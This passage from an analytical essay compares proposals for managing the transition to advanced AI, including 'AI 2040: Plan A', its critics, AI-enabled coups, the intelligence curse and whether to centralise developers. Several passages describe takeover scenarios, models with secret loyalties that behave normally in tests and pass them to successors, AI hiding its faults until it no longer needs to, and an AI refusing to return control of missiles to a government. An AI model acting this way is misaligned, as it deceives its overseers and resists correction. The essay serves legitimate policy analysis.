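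Resilience against a slow loss of influence would mean keeping the ability to do without AI. A council could have a few officers assess applications by hand each month, so that it could switch the software off if necessary. The 2025 guide acknowledges that the original essay should have been clearer about the value of resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. But spare capacity costs money every year and may never look useful, so it is among the first things a council would cut. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. In November 2026, with Bommasani, they still called it "the most neglected component". Adaptation may be slow by default, but nothing in their account ensures that governments will build resilience.

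### What would count for and against the view

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a breakthrough in AI capability should not count against its view, nor a disappointing model in its favour, because the view concerns what happens after a model exists. The essay proposes watching how fast AI is adopted in consequential work, and in April 2025 it reported no rapid adoption there. It would be strong evidence against the view if courts, hospitals or benefits agencies handed over important decisions within a year or two of a new product, or if companies let agents reorganise whole departments without the years of experiment that electrification needed. If working hours with AI and the number of decisions left to it both rose slowly through the 2030s, despite much better models, the view would look right about pace.

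Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for self-improving AI. In 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but that their view was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Their assessment of how close researchers were looks much weaker now, given METR's findings on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Their own position has also shifted. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He also warned AI researchers that letting AI take over much of their work without clear boundaries would strengthen the political backlash. By November, Kapoor and colleagues had begun testing whether agents can do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' first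 papers, but AI can speed up a laboratory's research long before it can write a good paper by itself.

Slow adoption alone can't settle the dispute with Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on AI spreading quickly. The 2025 guide treats the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. Organisations that have used AI for a long time offer a better test of control. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence is justified if these organisations regularly overrule AI, change how it works and sometimes stop using it. If the organisations can no longer work without it, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong that people stay in charge, even if adoption was as slow as they predicted.

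## AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence by about ten years

Narayanan and Kapoor think laws and habits will slow AI down without special effort. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI, thinks superintelligence will arrive within a few years unless governments delay it. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described an AI race that ended in disaster, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

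The plan slows the growth of AI's abilities but encourages rapid adoption. People would therefore spend years alongside AI that can do nearly all their work, the situation that most worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### A deal, a pause and a handover

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out the story year by year. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election. In 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. All new training stops while the two countries locate the world's AI chips. Development restarts in 2030 under shared rules, and most other countries take part. In 2035 AI matches or beats the top human experts in every field, and governments stop it from becoming more capable. Researchers spend the next five years learning to make AI pursue the goals people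 intend. In 2040 regulators let development continue towards superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and is one of the plan's six authors, explained its four principles in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first is to gain time by preventing an intelligence explosion. The second is to make AI research almost completely public, while customers' conversations with AI stay private. Outsiders could then spot unsafe methods and see what values a company trains into its models. The third is to spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. The fourth is to keep the deal reversible. If it collapses, the parties destroy the data centres they have built since it began, so that a new race would start roughly where the old one stopped.

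Each of the two governments would inspect the other's data centres and build its own new ones where the other could destroy them, so neither would have to trust the other.

In July the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. By October their range was 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. His co-author Eli Lifland is more pessimistic and gives the plan a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with only 25 percent for a full-speed race. All five authors who made estimates think such a race is the most likely path.

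Lifland also puts the chance of a great future under Plan A at only 42 percent, so he must think there is a substantial chance that the world avoids an AI takeover but still turns out much worse than it could. Gradual disempowerment is one way that could happen.

### What sets the length of the delay

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan doesn't recommend a longer delay. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties between Washington and Moscow survived for decades. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a university-scale computer might be enough to build one. And while the world waits for AI that could help, it remains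 exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

These are all reasons why a delay can't last forever, and none of them concerns how long courts, schools or voters need to adapt. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Legislatures would get no comparable boost. He expects social change to happen at a pace between human speed and machine speed, because people will think no faster than they do now but will constantly consult AI assistants that think faster.

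If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely. That would give institutions more time to adapt, but the economy would already have stopped needing most people.

### An economy that needs few workers

In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, compared with about 3 percent in a normal year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, puts growth at a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039. Rodriguez and Cox put it at about 85 percent by 2032–33, and say that countries later cap it at one doubling a year by limiting computing power. Hamamoto reports that AI and robots do 20 percent of all work by value in 2032 and 85 percent in 2035. By comparison, factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity.

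In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The text has been revised repeatedly, and in the October version employment falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. To replace lost wages, the government pays every adult a citizens' dividend, funded by fees that companies pay for permits to run robots and AI chips. In the launch version, the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In the October version, it rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. These sums are in 2025 dollars and assume that machines make most goods very cheap, while land becomes more expensive.

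Many readers find this growth implausible. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that he doubted any realistic scenario could include 50 percent growth in one year. The sympathetic reviewer expects 30 to 60 percent a year. Slower growth would be reassuring if it meant people kept their jobs for longer. But if AI took the jobs on schedule and output grew less than Plan A projects, just as many people would be out of work, with a much smaller dividend to share among them.

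The pause in 2035 holds AI at a level that Kokotajlo hopes people can still contain. That helps against a machine takeover, but most of the loss of work that Kulveit and colleagues fear happens before the pause begins. Competition could also keep removing human review during five more years at that level, as in the selection model applied earlier to share trading.

Kokotajlo's preferred order of automation sharpens this tension. He told Rodriguez it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". That order makes sense if the main danger is a secret intelligence explosion, but it also means that nurses and accountants lose their bargaining power before AI researchers do. In September Kokotajlo urged a Senate subcommittee to cut the share of computing power that leading companies use for AI research from around half to about 10 percent. That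 would free chips for serving customers, many of whom would use the AI to replace staff.

AI 2040: Plan A argues in one passage that a pause gives people who don't control the smartest AIs a chance to realize what is happening "before they lose their leverage". In the early 2030s those people would still have jobs and could threaten to strike. By 2036 a general strike would involve only about one American in twelve.

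### What could replace the leverage of work

The dividend protects people against absolute disempowerment, because nobody with $1 million a year would go hungry if prices are as the authors expect. Paying every adult the same amount also removes some of the fights over shares that David Duvenaud predicts. But people would still have the one-sided dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

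Under the plan, payments follow bargaining power. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 when Americans first get $45,000, and $9,000 when Americans get $1 million. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this "a concession to political reality" and doesn't consider it fair. Countries other than the two superpowers share 45 percent of the world's computing power and robots, but most of that goes to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centres or make chips. Americans would get more than foreigners because they can vote for the government that pays them, so their income would be safe only while their votes still influenced that government.

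The dividend would also give voters a financial reason to oppose limits on robots and data centres. In 2032 the United States may run 80 million robots, each with a permit that costs around $200,000. If the government sold 60 million new permits in a year, it would raise $12 trillion, or about $45,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. Allowing fewer robots would shrink that payment. Alexander writes that the payment is tied to computing power, so slowing the construction of data centres would also reduce it.

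Public research and wide diffusion do more for people's influence. Kokotajlo compares AI in the mid-2030s to food with its ingredients listed on the label. Many companies would sell equivalent systems, and anyone could check how those systems were trained, so one company would find it hard to sway an election or hide its AI's loyalty to its chief executive. These measures mainly address power concentration, and even with many honest companies selling AI, almost everyone could still be left without work that anybody needed.

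Alexander says the authors' hope for better politics depends on AI forecasters and advisers. Voters and politicians would learn to trust them because their predictions kept coming true, and would then support wiser policies. Such an adviser might warn people that they were losing influence, which would answer one of the strongest worries about gradual change. But Kokotajlo expects AI to come up with many of the ideas that replace today's ideologies. Plan A proposes a heavy tax on AI persuasion, though its authors admit that they "don't love" this solution.

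The people who exposed Robodebt could check its calculations with payslips and a calculator. A citizen in 2037 would have to check one AI adviser by asking another, perhaps from a different country. This is a real safeguard if the advisers have different faults, but a weaker one if every company has learned from the same published methods.

### The "dry tinder" problem

The plan restricts new algorithms more tightly than new hardware, because people can switch off a data centre but can't take back a published algorithm. Larger models may also be safer than models with cleverer algorithms, because developers can more easily keep the larger models' reasoning in readable words. The drawback is that the world accumulates an enormous amount of computing power during the delay.

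Tom Davidson, whose objections to gradual disempowerment appeared earlier, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he takes the authors' own estimate that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of C when the deal fails, then

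speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

By 2033, C is about 100, so the explosion runs 25 (5²) times faster than in 2030. By 2040, C is about 10,000, so it runs roughly 600 (5⁴) times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States cheats, China can either destroy America's data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. In a nuclear stand-off both sides are safe as long as neither attacks, but here safety depends on someone being willing to attack. Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either, because a cheat with chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild them. China would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and with them most of the physical economy.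 Davidson points out that the chip designer Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to lift export controls on its chips, with far less money at stake.

He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make the decision instead, and bomb data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. That might make the threat believable. But it would also give machines one of the most consequential decisions in the world in order to preserve human control, with nobody on duty to question a false alarm as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

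Davidson leans towards a different order, in which governments would first ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved unsafe, they could allow more hardware later, whereas if they had started with hardware, they would have to demolish it to change course. The drawbacks are that software leaks easily to secret projects and that AI might come to reason in ways people can't read. Davidson doesn't mention that this order would also benefit workers, because with fewer chips, companies could run fewer AIs to replace them.

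The sympathetic reviewer replies that speed may not be the main source of danger. How much people know about alignment when an intelligence explosion starts also matters, and they would have learned a good deal during several years of delay. The explosion also might not run at its maximum speed. Davidson thinks the problem is minor for anyone who already considers disaster almost certain, but serious for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects chip shortages to prevent a fast explosion without the plan, because for that person the plan creates a new danger.

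### Could people go back?

Davidson's doubts concern a crisis between governments, but a society might also want to reverse course in peacetime because its members had decided they no longer had enough say. The table shows how much income Americans would give up by returning to the output of 2031, based on the scenario's growth rates of 50 percent in 2032 and 80 percent in each later year.

| Year of return | Output compared with 2031 | Income given up |
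|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2033 | 2.7 times | 63% |
| 2035 | 8.7 times | 89% |
| 2037 | 28 times | 96% |
| 2039 | 92 times | 99% |

In the Great Depression, American output fell by more than a quarter. The table still understates how hard a return would be, because it assumes that people could produce as much as they did in 2031 on the day the machines stopped. By 2037 most people would have been out of work for years. Students would have had little reason to train as electricians or surgeons, and companies would have designed their factories for robots. The reversibility principle would not help, because it restores the old amount of computing power but leaves the workforce as it is.

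A country could halt AI progress more easily than reverse it. It could keep AI at the level of 2035 for another twenty years and live on the income it produces. It could also give particular jobs back to people, for instance by requiring human judges, police officers and tax inspectors. Wealth would make this easier. A council today struggles to fund a few spare planning officers, but an economy 28 times as large could easily pay a tenth of its adults to keep practising essential work without machines.

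Hamamoto, who advises companies on AI, says that for a business, the reversibility principle means keeping a manual way to run each process. The plan's four principles don't include having governments do the same for power grids or courts. Governments would have to start in the early 2030s, while experienced people were still there to teach the manual methods.

### Who settles disputes, and who can watch

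The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn raises three objections in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. The first is that the plan describes in detail how governments could destroy each other's computers, but hardly describes how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job in 2031. Chinese regulators think it is safe but American regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China gives way. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

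Kokotajlo replied that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone designed one, and that even without it, public research and mutual vulnerability are better than the present situation. 1a3orn answered that a radar station can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether a dangerous AI project was under way, and they would disagree. A government might also use the power to destroy data centres for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy came to rely less on chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

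1a3orn also doubts that China would think it needed a deal. The American lead in AI was perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. Kokotajlo agreed that the argument for China's cooperation would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't believe that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want an agreement.

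The third objection, surveillance, bears most directly on people's influence. Governments would have physical access to most of the computers that run AI. Under the plan, AI services guaranteed to keep no record of what users type could use the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100s, a standard AI chip. Services without this guarantee could use up to 100 billion, a million times as many. 1a3orn points out that people would by then be planning their businesses and political campaigns with AI, so a government that could read everything they typed would know its opponents' plans.

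Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse in a race that left fewer companies in charge. But he conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without its ban on new open-weight models. Those changes are worth making because people who can't strike would depend more on organising, which is hard to do against a government that can read every draft they write.

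### Trial and error

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to any grand plan. He thinks societies have usually coped with new technology by trial and error, and should do so again, with precautions for narrow dangers such as engineered diseases. In his view, a plan this detailed leaves too little room to learn. He also fears the state more than he fears companies, because states committed most of the horrors of the past and the plan would give them powerful new tools.

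*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's nine objections and answers each. It argues that companies in a race have a few months at most to test ways of aligning AI, whereas Plan A allows ten more years and lets anyone study the results. It says the authors do not want to nationalise AI companies, and notes that an American president can already put heavy pressure on those companies through emergency powers and export controls. Several readers thought the reply unfair to Krier because it treated some ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations. One pointed out that forcing companies to publish all their research is a very large, untested change. Thomas Larsen, the plan's lead author, agreed in the discussion that the plan would involve governments more than they are today, and that this is a real drawback if governments are likely to misuse the role.

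AI 2040 has the better argument on alignment. Trial and error works when people can see the errors and survive them, but Kokotajlo mainly worries about an AI that hides its faults until it no longer needs to. Krier's objection is harder to answer when it comes to the economy. Machines' share of work rises from 20 to 85 percent in three years, which is barely enough time for a government to finish one experiment with a new benefit or a new kind of job. Countries could learn from each other, but all of them would be changing at once.

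Much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Krier doubts that output will grow by 50 percent in 2032, or that AI systems will soon replace almost all labour. If he is right, Plan A would demand large sacrifices to address a problem that societies had decades to work on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who doesn't know whether to expect such rapid change. Buterin thinks the plan's critics are naive in their own way, because they don't seem to fear that people would lose their "hard power" if machines did every task better.

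AI Futures Project has since become less committed to Plan A's sequence. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek a wider agreement afterwards. One option would reserve perhaps 70 percent of a company's computing power for customers. Like Kokotajlo's advice to the Senate, this would slow AI research and speed up AI's arrival in the workplace.

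### Passing the torch

Even if everything in *AI 2040* works, people don't stay in charge. By 2040 they have entrusted so many institutions to AI that they could no longer shut it all down if they wanted to. The years of human control are meant to make this handover safe. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, one of its authors wrote that people should "mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point". The same author conceded that it may be very difficult to make AI competent enough at philosophy to deserve that trust.

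Alexander describes a more limited arrangement in which AI would take over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, such as the nuclear arsenal, while elected leaders kept the policy layer and made everyday decisions. His reason is that once AI is reliably aligned, the remaining dangers come from people who break treaties or attempt coups. The AIs would then largely decide how much longer to delay superintelligence, and could take until 2100 to develop it if they thought that necessary.

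Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the plan, would prefer that people hand over control to AI more slowly, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that researchers who rely on AI will reach wrong answers about alignment, but he thinks the attempt might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop AI development altogether.

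"AI 2040: Plan A" makes its strongest case by comparison with the alternative it predicts, a race in which people would lose control within about a year with no chance to decide. Plan A would at least make the handover a public decision. But voters would face that decision when few of them worked, their income came from machines, and they relied on AI for advice about whether to trust AI. David Duvenaud's argument for keeping the choice open applies fully here.

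Alexander's division of government would also be hard to maintain. An AI that controls the missiles and must refuse to help with a coup has to decide what counts as a coup. If a later government tried to take the missiles back, the AI might well treat the attempt as a coup.

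## Many competing developers or a few controllers: the risks on each side

Under Plan A, other companies and countries would catch up with today's leaders, so that nobody could use a large lead in AI to dominate everyone else. How much such a lead is worth depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every D months. A developer that is L months ahead can then automate tasks

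2^(L/D)

times as long as its nearest rival can. 1a3orn put the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. At one doubling every seven months, the rate METR measured up to early 2025, that lead is worth a factor of 2.2. If AI took over its own research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same eight months would be worth a factor of 256. Task length is only a rough stand-in for power, but a lead that rivals can live with at one speed could be decisive at another.

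A slow transition also gives rivals time to catch up, which divides power among more developers, but each added developer is another competitor that can gain by dropping human review. If governments impose the slow pace, someone has to be strong enough to stop any developer who wants to go faster. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a global body that would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that this would cover models smaller than GPT-2, which was released in 2019. They also note that PauseAI admits that centralising AI might make a takeover more likely.

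Narayanan and Kapoor expect habits and rules in many separate industries to slow the adoption of AI, so no central body is needed to impose the delay. But these habits and rules wouldn't stop one company from pulling far ahead in capability.

### Seizing power with AI

A general needs soldiers to overthrow a government, and a president needs police and officials to cancel an election. The soldiers, police and officials can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check by doing their work.

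A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Suppose an army buys robots that follow all the president's orders, even illegal ones. Each purchase might look like ordinary modernisation, but eventually the president would no longer need soldiers' consent.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company could have a model trained to serve the executive's interests while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and a government might later put them in charge of its weapons without knowing about the loyalty.

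A few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. If AI took over a company's research and made years of progress in months, the chief executive could keep the newest models in-house. Millions of copies could then plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons before outsiders knew the models existed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against AI helping with coups, and to build those rules into the systems. They say AI in government and the armed forces should follow the law rather than the wishes of one official. Independent experts should check models for secret loyalties, and developers should tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest models, so that a legislature, for example, could use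 AI as good as the president's to examine what the president's AI was doing.

No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for these safeguards rests on reasoning about what soldiers and officials now prevent. That case is most convincing when someone gains a sudden lead, which exclusive access requires almost by definition. A leader could build up loyal or secretly loyal systems over many years, but would then have to hide the plan from rival companies and other branches of government that have AI of similar quality.

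### Losing the reason to serve people

Drago and Laine describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten their leaders' hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI can do people's jobs, the financial reason disappears. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse, in which some oil and mineral states neglect citizens whose work they don't need.

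They expect it to begin inside large office-based companies. A company first hires fewer graduates, because AI can do entry-level work, and doesn't replace the junior staff it promotes. Managers then use a recession as an excuse for layoffs, and better AI starts to replace the managers too. In the last and most speculative stage, the board finds that the company runs better without human executives. Unions, regulation and sceptical investors could slow this down, though competition pushes companies to move faster.

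Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state spends $150,000 educating a child who will later pay $400,000 in tax. The state gains $250,000. If AI takes most of the jobs and she will pay only $50,000, the state loses $100,000. Drago and Laine argue that the state would then have no incentive to fund schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, so rich states still depend mostly on what people earn and spend.

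Drago and Laine also borrow an example from MacInnes and co-authors' article on how competition shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power spread to more people. Whether AI resembles bronze or iron may depend partly on what developers build. Drago and Laine want developers to favour tools that make people more productive over tools that replace them.

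Pensioners are a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument. They pay less tax than workers, but politicians court them because they vote. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse but doubt that it is enough, because a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people could fall behind one that doesn't. Pensioners also have working children, and most workers expect to become pensioners. A population that lived entirely on state payments would have no such allies among workers.

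Drago and Laine expect AI to improve gradually, with several developers near the front, and still expect the intelligence curse to take hold. In their account, the winners are probably people at first, which fits Davidson's view that gradual disempowerment would mostly end in concentrated power.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Qureshi, introducing an interview with her, writes that the question may become "whether elections continue to matter at all". Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI will make some people or companies extremely rich, and they can turn that wealth into other kinds of power. Her big worry is that society will become less able to understand what is happening, so people who would object may not realise that they should.

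### Four combinations of pace and number

The table shows how people would most likely lose control in each of four situations. The situations are simplified, and "few" can mean companies or governments.

| | Few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A small group uses a sudden lead to seize power, or loses control of its own AI. | Rivals skip safety work to keep up, and a misaligned system escapes control. |
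| **Slow** | Leaders who control AI gradually stop needing workers, and elections come to matter less. | Competition removes human review until nobody directs the whole economy. |

At the end of 2026, progress is fast and several companies are close to the front. That could change quickly, because a small lead becomes more valuable if AI research speeds up.

A slow transition with many developers could also turn into a fast one with a single winner. In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Davidson argues that during the pause, more and more companies and countries would acquire the chips and methods for a very fast intelligence explosion. If the deal failed, one of them might reach superintelligence within a week. Each would know this, and so have a reason to cheat first. Davidson particularly fears that China could win such a race, because Plan A would make all algorithms public and narrow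 the gap in computing power. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still supports the plan's basic logic, because he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

### One national project or several companies?

The trade-off is clearest in the debate over whether the United States should merge its leading AI efforts into one national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* criticizes the commission's report for giving almost no reasons for this, its first recommendation. Leopold Aschenbrenner,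 a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that the US government would take a leading role around 2026 or 2027.

Supporters of having a few controllers mainly cite security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) contends that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

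Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the consequences of merging Western AGI efforts into a single project. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but regulation could also restrain that race, and rivals sometimes compete to look safer. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own companies in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract stronger attacks.

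The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its abuses and no commercial pressure to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could. Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably do more harm than good. That conclusion depends on an estimate that the chance of misaligned AI causing catastrophe is below 10 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent and thinks a merger would substantially reduce it could reasonably conclude the opposite.

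The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 gives each side some support. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service. It then labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. Under a national project, no separate company could have refused. But Anthropic's refusal achieved little, because the military could use another developer's model, Grok, instead.

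The US government has since gained influence without taking ownership. An executive order in June rejected licensing but created a voluntary 30-day review of advanced models before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says "soft nationalization" is already under way, and argues that the dispute over Fable 5 showed there is no settled rule for who decides when a model is safe to release. It expects that a Chinese breakthrough or heavy military dependence on AI would push Washington further toward nationalization. China has less need to seize its companies because officials can already steer them through registration rules, procurement and access to chips.

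Calls for full nationalisation now often come from people who distrust the companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that both companies promised at first to serve humanity but ended up protecting investors. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) objects to leaving such a dangerous technology to "oligarchs". On the other side, Lawfare published a warning that secretive, centralised development would concentrate power and damage public trust. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control.

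Merging AI developers into a national project wouldn't necessarily slow development. *Soft Nationalization* argues that Washington will not choose a slower pace without an agreement that includes China. Unless such an agreement came first, a merger would probably lead to fast progress with few developers, the situation in which a coup is easiest.

There are compromises between one project and many. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, and safety testing. Private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. The project could not sell services itself, so it would have less opportunity to charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. Another option is to have several developers who need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model. Forethought's *An international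 project to develop AGI* considers sharing one project among countries, so that no single president would be in charge.

According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND recently advised the United States to keep its options open because nobody knows which path is best. That is sensible as long as the country can still change course, but merging several companies would be much easier than breaking up a project that already had the world's strongest AI.

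### Do the two risks pull in opposite directions?

With more developers, there are more chances for one of them to build a misaligned system, but also more outsiders who could expose a plot. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these effects compare. Suppose each project has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster by accident. Suppose also that if one project's leaders plan a coup, each of the other projects has a 30 percent chance of exposing it. With n projects,

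P(at least one accident) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

P(nobody exposes the plot) = 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

| Projects | At least one accident | Nobody exposes the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% |
| 3 | 6% | 49% |
| 5 | 10% | 24% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.1% |

On these numbers, adding projects makes a coup less likely and an accident more likely, but the trade-off worsens as their number grows. Going from one project to five cuts the chance that a coup plot stays hidden by three-quarters and adds 8 percentage points of accident risk. Going from ten to twenty adds 15 points of accident risk and barely reduces the risk of a coup. If these numbers are roughly right, a handful of well-regulated developers would be better than one or dozens.

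The model treats projects as independent, but they are not. Projects that use the same methods may share the same flaw, so extra projects would add less accident risk than the table suggests. But competition could make each project more careless, which would add more risk. *AI centralization and the one ring* mostly warns against a single project, but it accepts that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers.

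The risks of a human coup and an AI takeover can rise together. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize control and couldn't easily use people to supervise it. Safeguards against coups would therefore also prevent some AI takeovers.

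The conflict also weakens when the question is whether ordinary people keep their influence. *Extreme power concentration* points out that even AI that does exactly what its operators want gives them immense power by gradually removing the need for other people. Adding developers divides that power among more operators but doesn't return it to the people they no longer need.

So governments face this trade-off when they choose how many developers to allow and how tightly to control them, but it is much weaker for measures that limit what any developer or leader can do with AI.

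### Measures that reduce both risks

Plan A also calls for developers to be open about what they train their models to do, which is probably the least burdensome such measure. A company could publish how its model should behave but keep its training methods secret to avoid helping rivals and criminals. Auditors would still need access to the model to check whether it behaves as the company says it should.

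Limits on AI's obedience to any one person would also help. A law could require military AI to refuse illegal commands and to get approval from several separate offices before any major operation. That would make a coup harder, and it would give more people leverage, because their cooperation would still be needed. Neither benefit would last if officials began giving approval as a formality.

Broad ownership could give people income and votes that don't depend on their jobs. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a public fund would hold the shares and give Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards. Three days later, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies.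 David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

Sacks's objection is strong against shares that the president controls, because the same person could direct both the state and its AI suppliers. It is weaker against a fund whose votes really belong to citizens. Either version would create a financial reason to oppose limits on automation, as Plan A's dividend would. The income is also uncertain, because OpenAI's own documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

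Drago and Laine also propose making society harder to attack. They would have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, have governments monitor wastewater for new diseases, and use AI to rewrite insecure old software. If one reckless developer or criminal could do less damage, governments would have less reason to put AI under central control.

### Measures that trade one risk for the other

Central licensing would let a regulator stop a reckless developer and prevent companies from gaining an advantage by cutting safety work. It would also give that regulator, and whoever appoints it, power over who may build such an important technology. Large companies could shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. According to The Cairo Review, tighter American control makes open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones, so some users would switch to models the regulator can't control.

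Once a developer openly releases a model for anyone to download, no company can charge a monopoly price for it, and people can use it in private. But users can also remove its safeguards, and no regulator can make them keep a person in charge of what it does.

Forethought suggests a middle course in which the leading developer would have to sell rivals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of any system trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would limit the developer's lead while keeping the strongest models out of public hands. But leaked weights could not be recalled, whereas a legislature could write a licensing law to expire unless renewed.

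## Measuring how much influence people still have, and using it to set the pace

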